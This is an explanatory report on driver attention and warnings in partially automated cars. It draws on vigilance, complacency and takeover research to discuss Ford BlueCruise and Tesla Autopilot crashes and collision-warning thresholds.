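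One group of drivers had no warning system, and another had a system that sounded only for the five real threats. The other two groups heard those five warnings and twelve needless ones, so 29 percent of their alarms signaled a real threat. In one of these groups, each needless alarm accompanied a harmless event, and the driver could see what had set it off. In the other, the needless alarms seemed to sound at random, as they might with a noisy sensor.

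The two groups heard equally unreliable alarms, but drivers braked for 82 percent of the needless alarms that they could explain and for only 35 percent of the random ones. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since the explicable alarms came with a visible event. But the groups also differed later, when a real threat developed gradually. Drivers who had heard random alarms slowed less than those with the accurate system and swerved more often, while drivers who had heard explicable alarms braked more often than any other group. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in the system was 2.5 with random alarms, 3.3 with accurate alarms only and 3.8 with explicable ones.

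This suggests that carmakers shouldn't treat all unneeded alarms as equally harmful. An alarm for a car edging out of a parking space may even make the driver more responsive. An alarm for a bridge is more likely to damage trust, because the driver looks up and finds an empty road. Radar makes this second kind of mistake with stationary objects.

The case for giving no warning is weaker when drivers are distracted. Half of the drivers in the study also had to search for phrases on a touchscreen. Among them, those with any of the three warning systems, including the one with random alarms, lifted off the accelerator sooner than those with none. So even an unreliable warning helped the drivers who were least likely to notice the danger by themselves.

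The experiment probably exaggerates how quickly trust declines in real cars. Its drivers heard twelve needless alarms in roughly 16 miles, whereas Lees and Lee cite a road test that recorded 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles over 49,000 miles with the warning system on. Neither kind of needless alarm made a measurable difference to how drivers handled the last event, when a parked car pulled out suddenly, and collisions were too rare to compare the groups. The simulator drivers also steered and controlled their speed throughout, unlike drivers using partial automation.

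### Do carmakers undervalue a miss?

The decision rule is only as good as the maker's estimate of the harm from a missed obstruction, and a maker can argue that this harm is small if the driver will deal with the obstruction anyway. Suppose that a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a false chime, and that a warning always prevents it. If nobody is watching the road, the threshold in the earlier example is a likelihood ratio of about 100, so a flag with a ratio of 990 should set off the chime. If the maker instead assumes that drivers will avoid 99 percent of obstructions unaided, the average harm from a miss falls to that of 10 false chimes, the threshold rises to about 10,000, and the same flag triggers no warning. With these numbers, the car stops warning the driver when the assumed figure passes about 90 percent.

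In its public statements, Ford does rely on the driver in this way. *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, by Jacobs, quotes a Ford statement that the system "is safer than driving unassisted" if "drivers pay attention". ArcaMax reported that, after the NTSB's findings, Ford noted that adjusting speed to the road conditions is always the driver's responsibility. Both statements are consistent with the definition of Level 2, but they are a weak basis for setting a warning threshold because drivers who aren't paying attention need the warning most.

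The NTSB made a similar criticism of Ford for letting drivers set the cruise control well above the speed limit. It wrote that expecting drivers to understand the system's limits while they judge the risk of speeding "is not an effective safety strategy". Jacobs reports that in studies Ford ran in 2019, before the launch, more than half of the participants pressed the wrong buttons or wrongly believed that the system would correct lane drift. Ford says that it fixed the problem with redesigns. Those redesigns changed displays and the wording of alerts, but clearer wording does not help a driver who gets no alert.

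Carmakers can reasonably reply that false alarms can also kill people. Phantom braking can cause crashes, and a driver fed up with it may switch off emergency braking. The drivers of the Mach-Es in the two fatal crashes could have done so for the rest of a trip and kept using BlueCruise, although neither did. According to ArcaMax, BlueCruise versions 1.4 and later work only when emergency braking is on.

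That reply supports Ford's decision not to let the cruise control brake for every doubtful echo at 75 mph, but it is a much weaker argument against sounding a chime. NHTSA evidently thinks braking can improve too, since its standard FMVSS 127 will require emergency braking to activate for stationary vehicles at up to about 90 mph. Outsiders can't tell whether Ford set the threshold for the chime too high without knowing what it is. The answer also depends heavily on how often people using these systems are watching the road.

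## Why people stop watching a system that usually works

A driver using partial automation has to watch for failures that almost never happen. According to the standard psychological account, people are bad at watching for rare events, and they come to trust a system that keeps working. They then turn their attention to other things and aren't ready when the system eventually fails. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this account than for others, and much of it comes from aviation and industry.

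### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and highly motivated, but the longer they watched their screens, the more signals they missed. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, a psychologist, to investigate, and in 1948 he published the results of his Clock Test. Observers watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and had to report when it occasionally moved a double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

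People get worse at detecting signals the longer they keep watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Many experiments have reproduced it. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. People also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer.

An observer who misses a signal may have failed to perceive it, or may have become less willing to report it. Researchers can use signal detection theory to separate these explanations. In many of the experiments, observers could still tell signals from other events as well as before, but they wanted stronger evidence before they responded. They may have learned how rare the signals were, so part of the decline in detection may be a sensible adjustment. But the same adjustment would make a driver who has passed a thousand harmless shapes by the roadside slower to recognise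 the one that is a stopped car.

Driving differs from these experiments in ways that should help the driver. A stopped car usually stays in view for several seconds, and people detect long signals more easily than brief ones. Watching traffic is also more complicated than watching a dial. In a few experiments with 6 to 36 places to watch, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although it was far from perfect throughout. The vigilance decrement therefore can't fully explain a crash like the one in San Antonio, where the driver was looking at a navigation screen.

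### How reliable automation earns trust

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied people who supervise automated industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she cited Mackworth's work as evidence that nobody can watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. She concluded that where someone must notice an improbable event quickly, the designer has to provide an alarm. The decline of about 10 percent that Mackworth found does not support so strong a claim about attention, but her conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because even a slightly inattentive person will miss some events.

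She then asked who would notice if the alarm system itself failed. She doubted that the operator would, because people do not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously". BlueCruise's failure in San Antonio was not obvious, because the car kept holding its lane and speed as it approached the Honda.

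Operators who only monitor also lose some of their ability to take over, partly because physical skills deteriorate without practice. Those who control a plant by hand also keep track of what it is doing and is likely to do next. Building up this knowledge takes time, and some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do it. Someone who has to intervene suddenly must act on much less information. A driver who looks up from a phone has a similar problem, because they have not been following the traffic around the car.

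Bainbridge did not test her argument experimentally. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested part of it with 40 people in a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, over four 30-minute sessions. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

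After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied, so boredom alone doesn't explain the result. People seem to have stopped checking the automation when it behaved predictably and they had something else to do.

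Both kinds of driver can end up with a second task. The owner of a partially automated car is supposed to have only one job, but a phone or a touchscreen can easily become another. Uber gave its safety operators a second task when it removed the colleague who had taken notes. The NASA-funded experiment used a desktop simulator in which a missed failure hurt nobody, so people might monitor a real car more carefully, although they would also encounter far fewer failures in one.

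In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly, and "disuse" to mean neglecting automation, often because of false alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate whatever they can without considering what this leaves for people to do. Uber's decision to give one operator both jobs is a reasonable example of abuse, although the operator who then relied too much on the software was misusing it.

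In a 2010 review of the research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. They were similarly pessimistic about using instructions to prevent automation bias, a related tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically. This is discouraging for testing companies that use safety operators, since their main advantage over carmakers is that they can train the person in the driver's seat. Training can teach operators what the software handles badly, but it can't be relied on to keep them checking after dozens of uneventful laps.

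### How rarely a driver meets a failure

Suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year with partial automation on, and the system silently fails to handle a dangerous situation at an illustrative rate of once every 5,000 miles on average. If the failures occur at random, the chance of meeting none over a given distance is e^(−distance / 5,000), where e is about 2.718. The table also gives results for systems that fail ten times as often and a tenth as often.

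| Average distance between failures | Average wait | Chance of no failure in the first month | Chance of no failure in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 miles | Under 3 weeks | 19% | Almost zero |
| 5,000 miles | 6 months | 85% | 14% |
| 50,000 miles | 5 years | 98% | 82% |

With the 500-mile system, most drivers would see a failure within a month. With the 5,000-mile system, 85 percent would get through the month without seeing one, and might reasonably start to think that the car could drive without them. At 60 mph, its failures would be about 83 hours apart. If each hazard were visible for 12 seconds, as the Honda was, the driver's attention would make a difference for only one second in every 25,000.

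Improving the system does not necessarily make the car safer by the same factor. Increasing the distance between failures from 5,000 to 50,000 miles cuts their number by 90 percent, but if drivers then missed 20 percent of the failures instead of 2 percent, there would be just as many crashes. There is no evidence that attention falls that steeply, and a more reliable system probably does reduce crashes overall, but a carmaker can't assume that drivers will remain equally good at catching failures.

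Drivers can also learn little from their own experience about the danger across all cars. If 100,000 people each drove 10,000 miles a year with the system that fails once every 5,000 miles, and missed one failure in every 1,000, there would be about 200 crashes a year, or one per driver every 500 years on average.

### Can looking away be rational?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected to the term "complacency" in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argued that someone with several things to watch must divide their attention, and that it makes sense to look less often at the one that rarely needs it. Even a person who divides attention perfectly will sometimes miss an event between looks, so a missed failure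 doesn't prove that the person was monitoring badly.

One reply is to calculate how often people ought to look and compare that with how often they do. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this approach to earlier data from a flight simulation. In the model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation used a less efficient strategy than they could have, which suggests that they had not simply adapted well to its reliability. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse, so the results don't clearly support either side.

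Looking away is much harder to justify in a car, because missing a hazard can do so much harm. Suppose a driver values an hour of not having to watch the road at $20 and a highway crash at a loss of $1 million, and every failure causes a crash if nobody is watching. Ignoring the road for long periods is then worthwhile only if failures are more than 50,000 hours apart, or 3 million miles at 60 mph. If the system failed once every 5,000 miles, an hour of inattention would gain the driver $20 and cost about $12,000 in expected harm. The calculation leaves out harm to others, and none of the three people killed in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes was in the Ford.

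Brief glances away from the road are easier to defend: if a hazard is visible for 12 seconds and the driver needs four to recognise it and act, the driver can safely look away for up to eight. But hazards are often visible for less time than that. In Philadelphia, a car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicles moments before the crash, according to the NTSB. A driver who times glances for an open road may have no time to react when the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals an obstruction.

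The driver also doesn't know the failure rate and has to estimate it from experience. Under a standard statistical rule, a driver who has gone a given distance without a failure can be 95 percent confident only that failures are, on average, at least a third of that distance apart. After 10,000 uneventful miles, the driver could be confident that the system fails no more than about once every 3,300 miles. To be equally confident that it fails no more than once every 3 million miles, the driver would need 9 million miles without a failure. A year of good performance can therefore make inattention feel safe before the driver has enough evidence that it is.

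Moray and Inagaki were right that a miss alone does not prove negligence, and their objection is a good reason to examine the system's design. But it doesn't justify reading messages on a highway in a car whose maker says it needs constant supervision.

### Where drivers look when the system is on

Studies on public roads generally show that drivers look away for longer when partial automation is on. In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) had ten people commute on a busy interstate for a week in a Tesla Model S, using Autopilot, its partial automation system, as much as they felt comfortable with. A research centre run by Toyota funded the study. Participants spent 74 percent of their glance time on the road ahead and 13 percent on the instrument panel. With the automation on, individual glances were longer, and so was the greatest total time drivers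 spent looking away within a cluster of glances.

The 74 percent figure is an average, so it can include long lapses. A driver who looks down for one second in every four is much safer than one who watches the road for 30 seconds and then reads a message for ten, though both watch the road 75 percent of the time.

Morando and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off without an emergency. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time and made fewer off-road glances related to driving. They did not compensate by looking ahead for longer between glances, according to a passage from the research quoted by ScienceAlert.

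*Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* draws on recordings of 19 drivers in Virginia whose cars had driver assistance. The drivers spent more time looking away from the road and were more likely to browse on their phones when the systems were active than when they were available but off.

These comparisons probably overstate the automation's effect. Drivers choose when to turn it on, and they may choose easy stretches of road where they would have looked at their phones anyway. They may also turn Autopilot off because they see something difficult coming, which would itself make them watch the road more closely.

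*Visual attention and steering wheel control* covers 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately after they turned Autopilot on, they looked down and towards the centre screen more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. The vigilance decrement takes minutes to appear, so it can't explain an immediate change. These owners seem to have treated the start of automation as a chance to do something else, presumably because they had learned to trust it on earlier trips.

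### How behaviour changes over a month

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) followed drivers who were new to the technology to see how their trust developed. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, they worked with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. They gave 20 volunteers either a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control or a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, which keeps the car centred in its lane. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they used a phone, operated the car's electronics or took their hands off the wheel.

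At the start, drivers were about equally likely to be disengaged whether they were driving manually, using adaptive cruise control alone, or using Pilot Assist. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. The change with adaptive cruise control alone was smaller. As the theory of complacency predicts, the change took time to develop and was larger with the system that did more of the driving.

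Some of these behaviours are more dangerous than others, since a driver can take both hands off the wheel and still watch the road. But Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) report in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* that the Volvo drivers also became more likely to look at and handle devices when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually.

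In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month after about an hour and a half of training. When the car did not detect enough steering input, Autopilot displayed an attention warning, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

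| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention warnings that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Attention warnings that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of warning episodes that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

As the month went on, the drivers triggered more warnings but answered them sooner, so fewer warnings escalated. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving. Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned when they could do other things before the system reacted. Four drivers were locked out a total of 16 times, and one of them accounted for 12.

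Altogether, the 14 drivers got 3,858 attention warnings in 12,161 miles, or about one every three miles. If Autopilot failed without warning once every 5,000 miles, as in the earlier example, a driver would get nearly 1,600 attention warnings for each failure. The driver would therefore get far more practice at satisfying the car's checks than at spotting what the car has missed.

The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men. The researchers examined behaviour mainly in the seconds around each warning, when a driver was more likely than usual to be inattentive, so the figures for hands on the wheel don't describe the whole drive. They are still useful evidence of change, because the researchers analysed these episodes in the same way each week.

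### What owners believe about their cars

Some drivers look away because they misunderstand what the system can do. In a 2024 study of regular users, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli found some who were comfortable treating their partially automated cars as self-driving. Mueller and colleagues also cite that study as evidence that drivers do forbidden things more often and for longer when the system is on, and that they believe this is safer than doing them while driving manually.

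The belief that looking away is safer with the system on is partly reasonable. A car that holds its lane is less likely to drift off the road while the driver unwraps a sandwich. But this applies only to hazards the system can handle. If the system hasn't detected a car stopped in the lane, the driver is no safer than someone who looks away during manual driving, and may look away for longer.

Marketing can encourage drivers to trust these systems too much. At the NTSB's March 2026 hearing on the Ford crashes, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, played a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed. Board members also worried that some drunk or drugged drivers think these systems can help them drive, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. A commercial doesn't prove that anyone was misled. Ford tells owners to stay ready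 to take control, but they also see the car work every day.

Correcting these beliefs would help some owners, but probably not all, because people can know that a system is imperfect and still not expect it to fail in the next ten seconds. Vasquez was a trained operator who knew that the Uber vehicle was experimental, yet she spent much of the trip looking down.

### Evidence that drivers stay vigilant

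Not every study supports this account. In 2019, Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined recordings of Tesla owners taking control from Autopilot, including in difficult situations, and reported that the drivers generally stayed vigilant enough to respond. This evidence is important because it comes from ordinary driving by people who used Autopilot regularly. How drivers respond is also a closer measure of safety than where they look, since a driver can look away often and still catch every problem.

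This measure is seriously limited because drivers take over only after noticing a reason to, so the takeovers it records are mostly successes. If a driver misses a hazard and nothing happens, there is no takeover to examine. The study could show that drivers handled the fairly common problems they met, but its sample was far too small to show how they would handle a rare one, such as an undetected car stopped on a dark highway.

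The participants were also Tesla owners who had agreed to have cameras in their cars, and early buyers may have been unusually interested in Autopilot's limits. If they often had to correct it, doing so may have kept them alert, much as varying reliability helped the participants in the 1993 flight simulation. The result would then fit the theory of complacency and might not hold for a system that needs less correction.

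In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues followed drivers for six to eight weeks. They found no significant rise in fatigue or fidgeting when drivers used Level 2 automation, compared with a control condition. They also argued that the secondary tasks they observed challenge the assumption that automation leads to dangerous distraction. The IIHS trial and the Virginia recordings provide evidence that automation does distract drivers, and differences between cars, roads and drivers may explain the conflicting results. Researchers should therefore be cautious about claiming that partial automation distracts everyone who uses it.

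The studies disagree mainly about how common driver inattention is and how much automation adds to it. For a person in a stopped car ahead, the driver's longest glance away from the road matters more than the average one. A system could leave most drivers as attentive as before and still allow a few to look away for ten seconds at 75 mph.

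## How drivers respond when no warning comes

A driver who looks away for ten seconds at 75 mph travels about 1,100 feet without seeing the road. If a car has stopped ahead, the driver has to look up, recognise the hazard, realise that the system will not deal with it, choose a response, and brake or steer. These steps can overlap. In manual driving, the driver does not have to work out whether a system will respond.

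An alert helps with some of these steps more than others.

| Step | Effect of an alert |
|---|---|
| Look up | A sound or vibration can bring the driver's eyes up quickly. The driver may not see a light on the dashboard. |
| Recognise the hazard | A forward collision warning indicates that something is ahead. An attention warning does not. |
| Realise that the system will not act | A request to intervene settles the matter. A collision warning only hints at it, since the car might still brake by itself. |
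| Choose a response | Little effect. The driver still has to find out whether the next lane is free. |
| Brake or steer | No effect on how well the tyres grip or how hard the driver brakes. |

Drivers also need time to understand an alert. In a survey for *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 86 percent of accident analysts expected drivers to need extra reaction time when a warning prompted them. An alert doesn't tell drivers what they missed while looking away, and a sudden failure may leave them no time to catch up, as *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out.

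### How much road a takeover uses

A car's stopping distance is its speed multiplied by the driver's reaction time, plus the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. US road designers commonly allow 2.5 seconds for reaction. At 70 mph (31.3 metres per second), the car covers 78 metres in that time. Braking hard, at 0.7 g, takes another 71 metres. The total is about 150 metres, which the car would cover in 4.8 seconds at its original speed, so the driver has to start reacting when the time to collision is at least 4.8 seconds.

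The table shows how this changes with the reaction time, and what happens if the driver only starts to react 2.5 seconds before impact.

| Reaction time | Time to collision needed to stop from 70 mph | Impact speed if the driver starts reacting at 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3.3 seconds | 41 mph |
| 1.5 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 52 mph |
| 2.5 seconds | 4.8 seconds | 70 mph |
| 4 seconds | 6.3 seconds | 70 mph |

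Collision warnings often come later than this. In NHTSA's long-standing consumer test, a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 45 mph passed if it warned the driver 2.1 seconds before impact. To stop in time at 0.7 g, the driver would have to start braking about 1.5 seconds before the projected impact, which leaves 0.6 seconds to react. In Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's software requested a warning 0.2 seconds before impact. A late warning can still make a crash less severe, but at highway speed it can't be the only thing that gets a driver's attention.

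Steering needs less time than braking. Moving two metres sideways at 0.4 g takes about one second at any speed, while braking to a stop from 70 mph requires the distance a car covers in 2.3 seconds at that speed. But the driver needs an empty lane to steer into and has to know that it is empty.

Reaction time doesn't explain the San Antonio crash. At 75 mph, a driver with a 2.5-second reaction time needs about 4.9 seconds to avoid a collision, and the Honda was in view for roughly twelve seconds.

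### When the car does ask

Researchers have studied takeovers with an alert far more than takeovers without one. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. On average, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task. They were also faster when the alert was a sound or vibration than when it was only visual or there was none. Age had no consistent effect.

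These are averages, and conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers. Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers behind the analysis, warned in a 2020 presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the mean. They described collisions as outliers in the distribution. They also pointed out that the analysis covered how quickly people took over but not how well they then drove, which matters because a driver can take the wheel within a second and still swerve into the next car.

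People respond to obstacles more slowly after resuming control from automation than when driving manually, according to Eriksson and Stanton (2017) and other work cited in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026).

### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of silent failures on a Swedish test track. Drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes and then encountered an obstacle in their lane. Of the 76 drivers who faced it, 21 (28 percent) crashed while looking at the obstacle.

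*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes these drives in more detail. The Volvo XC90 appeared to drive itself, but a person in the back seat controlled it. It followed another Volvo at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The researchers had told the drivers to supervise continuously and had explained what the system could not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixty of the drivers had received classroom training.

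The obstacle was either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. Drivers could first see it about 11 seconds before impact. The lead car then blocked their view until it swerved out of the lane, about three seconds before impact. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. At 43 mph, a driver who started braking at 0.7 g within about 1.7 seconds of the swerve could have stopped in time, and a driver who steered around the obstacle had slightly longer to react.

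| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off the wheel | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Obstacle was a car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Obstacle was a garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the system would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Almost all the drivers who crashed (95 percent) said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They had seen the obstacle but had not realised that they had to act themselves. About a third of them never put their hands on the wheel, nearly half never started to steer, and none braked. Drivers in the larger of the two experiments typically showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle, but did not steer until about a second and a half before. The lead car hid the obstacle for much of that time, so not all of the delay was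 hesitation.

Attention earlier in the drive may still have mattered. In an earlier analysis of the same drives, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. They were looking at the obstacle by the end, but may not have been following the situation closely enough to judge what the car would do.

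Drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may explain it by saying that they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link with trust as an association, not as proof of cause. But the drivers' explanation fits how they behaved. The result also casts doubt on whether instructions will solve the problem, because these drivers had heard about the system's limits no more than about an hour before they crashed.

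### Why drivers wait

One explanation for the delay is that drivers react to the difference between what they see and what they expect to see. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. As a car gets closer to an obstacle, the obstacle's image on the driver's eye expands, which researchers call looming. They measured looming as the rate of expansion divided by the size of the image, which is roughly 1 divided by the time to collision. In the model, evidence for braking, A, builds up like this:

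rate of change of A = k × (actual looming − expected looming) − m + random noise

The driver brakes when the accumulated evidence, A, reaches 1. The gain, k, sets how quickly evidence builds up, and m covers other reasons for or against braking. In manual driving, the driver expects no looming, so all of it counts as evidence. With adaptive cruise control on, the driver could brake later, because they may expect some looming while the system slows the car and discount it, or because they may be less alert, which would lower k.

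The researchers tested the model in a moving simulator with 49 drivers. Each followed a van at 100 km/h (62 mph), first with ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic, and then with adaptive cruise control. The van braked six times in each drive. In the second drive, the adaptive cruise control did not respond the third and sixth times the van braked, and it gave no warning.

Drivers braked significantly later when the system failed without warning than they did with ordinary cruise control, even though everyone drove with ordinary cruise control first and so had already practised braking for the van. They braked sooner at the second failure than at the first, presumably because they had learned by then that the system could fail. In a questionnaire, 27 drivers said they were first alerted by the system not braking as they expected, and 12 by the van coming too close. Nine had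 not noticed any failure.

Both versions of the model predicted the average delays fairly well. The version that assumed lower alertness fitted the data slightly better, with a gain of 1.6 instead of the 4.8 that fitted ordinary cruise control. But it needed an extra parameter and predicted a pattern across braking levels that the experiment didn't confirm. Which version is right could matter in practice, because clearer information about a system's limits might correct a false expectation but would do little to help a driver who was barely alert.

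As a rough illustration, suppose a stopped car comes into view three seconds ahead of a driver doing 70 mph. In the model without noise, a driver with the gain of 4.8 starts braking with about 2.4 seconds left, just enough to stop at 0.7 g. With the gain of 1.6, the driver starts braking with about 1.6 seconds left and hits the car at nearly 40 mph. The model was built for a braking vehicle ahead and for drivers who met the same event repeatedly, so this example shows only how a delay of under a second can determine whether the driver crashes.

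Newer evidence suggests that drivers may wait even when they have no reason to expect help. Lee and colleagues had 48 drivers travel simulated urban roads at 30 mph, both driving manually and using hands-off Level 2 automation. They told the drivers that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. The drivers mostly saw hazards equally early in both modes, but were slower to act with the automation on. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, they typically reacted 0.6 seconds before the situation became critical in manual driving and 0.4 seconds after that point with automation. The delay with automation was about 0.6 seconds for a pedestrian from the right and about one second for an oncoming car turning across their path.

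The drivers' behaviour can't easily be explained by saying they expected the car to brake, unless they forgot what the researchers had told them. The instructions may be partly responsible. Drivers had to keep the automation on as much as possible, which would discourage them from braking for a pedestrian who might stop at the kerb. Owners have a similar but weaker reason to wait, because braking switches off a system they have chosen to use.

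Taking their hands off the wheel might also slow drivers' responses. Lee and colleagues cite a simulator study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers responded faster to silent failures in hands-on than in hands-off automation. However, the Swedish drivers steered no earlier when they had to hold the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that holding the wheel could help more when the car steers wrongly than when there is an obstacle ahead.

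### When the steering fails

A car may also fail silently by following the wrong lane marking or going straight on at a bend. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, simulated this with 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds. Each completed 192 trials in which the car, following a bend at about 18 mph, began to drift, sometimes very slowly. In half the trials they also had to listen for target letters.

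The participants left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25 percent of the total. But they reacted more slowly when the car drifted more slowly. For every extra second the car would have taken to leave its lane, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to react and kept only 0.36 seconds as a safety margin. Listening for letters cut the margin by about 0.1 seconds and made reactions more variable, even though it did not require participants to look away.

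Differences between trials for the same person accounted for 61 percent of the variation in reaction time, and differences between people for 35 percent. Even if an employer selected the quickest safety operators, they could therefore still sometimes react late.

Mole and colleagues used the results to estimate how often drivers would leave the lane in other failures. If the car would leave its lane in two seconds if the driver did nothing, their model predicted that it would do so in 1.3 percent of failures, or 4.4 percent with the listening task. They considered these best-case figures, because participants knew that a failure was coming and had nothing to look at except the road. They then added one second for surprise, based on research into takeovers with an alert. With this delay, the model predicted that a car going straight on at a typical bend would leave its lane in more than 75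 percent of failures, either on a rural road at 60 mph or on a motorway at 70 mph.

That last figure is extrapolated from results at 18 mph with a desktop-style steering wheel, so it is not a reliable forecast for real cars. It does show how little room there is for delay. If a car leaves its lane in 1.6 seconds, as in the rural example, a driver who is one second late has almost no chance of keeping it in the lane.

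### A quick look at the road

Drivers who glance back and forth between a screen and the road may avoid much of this delay, depending on how long they look in each direction. William Horrey and Christopher Wickens argued in 2007 that, among drivers using in-vehicle devices, a small share of unusually long glances away from the road accounts for most of the crashes. Partial automation was not yet common, but their argument applies at least as well to a car that doesn't drift when the driver looks away.

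A brief look at the road may not be enough to spot a hazard either. Anna Kosovicheva, Jeremy Wolfe and Benjamin Wolfe (2022) showed people very short clips of road scenes and asked whether they contained a hazard. As in the vigilance experiments, people missed a larger share of the hazards when few of the clips contained one. The participants were not driving, and real drivers can look for longer. But a driver using partial automation who briefly checks the road between looks at a screen faces a similar task, with hazards far rarer than in these experiments.

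The NTSB found that the driver in San Antonio repeatedly looked away and made only minimal glances at the road, each of which could reset the timer for the car's distraction warning. A glance that resets the timer may still be too short for a driver to notice that a dark object ahead isn't moving.

### From the test track to the highway

These experiments show that drivers can respond late, or not at all, to a failure they have time to handle. They can't show how often this happens on public roads, because the researchers set the failure rate. The 28 percent crash rate comes from one staged event after 30 minutes of flawless automated driving, and could be quite different for someone who has owned the car for a year.

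It isn't clear whether these experiments overstate or understate how well drivers respond on ordinary roads, and making the danger realistic enough to find out would be unethical. People who know that they are in an experiment may watch more carefully than they would on the way home from work, and those who meet several failures in an hour learn to expect another. But someone on a test track may assume that the organisers won't let them get hurt. The Swedish drivers had no other traffic apart from the lead car, and the Leeds steering simulator had no motion or vehicle sounds, either of which might have revealed the failure sooner.

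The comparisons within each experiment are more trustworthy than the totals. In two experiments with different hazards and instructions, simulator drivers reacted later with automation than without it. A lack of realism that affected both conditions equally would not produce that difference.

### Notices that drivers miss

Even when the car tells the driver to take over, the message may not get through. Mole and colleagues point out that a purely visual alert is effectively a silent failure if the driver isn't looking at it. Ford had evidence of this before it launched BlueCruise, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, which draws on internal documents that Ford gave to NHTSA.

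In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, on a highway near Grand Rapids, Michigan. Eighty percent of them missed the first signal to take back control, a flashing green light, but noticed later warnings. One in four also wrongly believed that if Super Cruise's steering failed and the car left its lane, the system would bring it back. General Motors replied that the study doesn't reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving.

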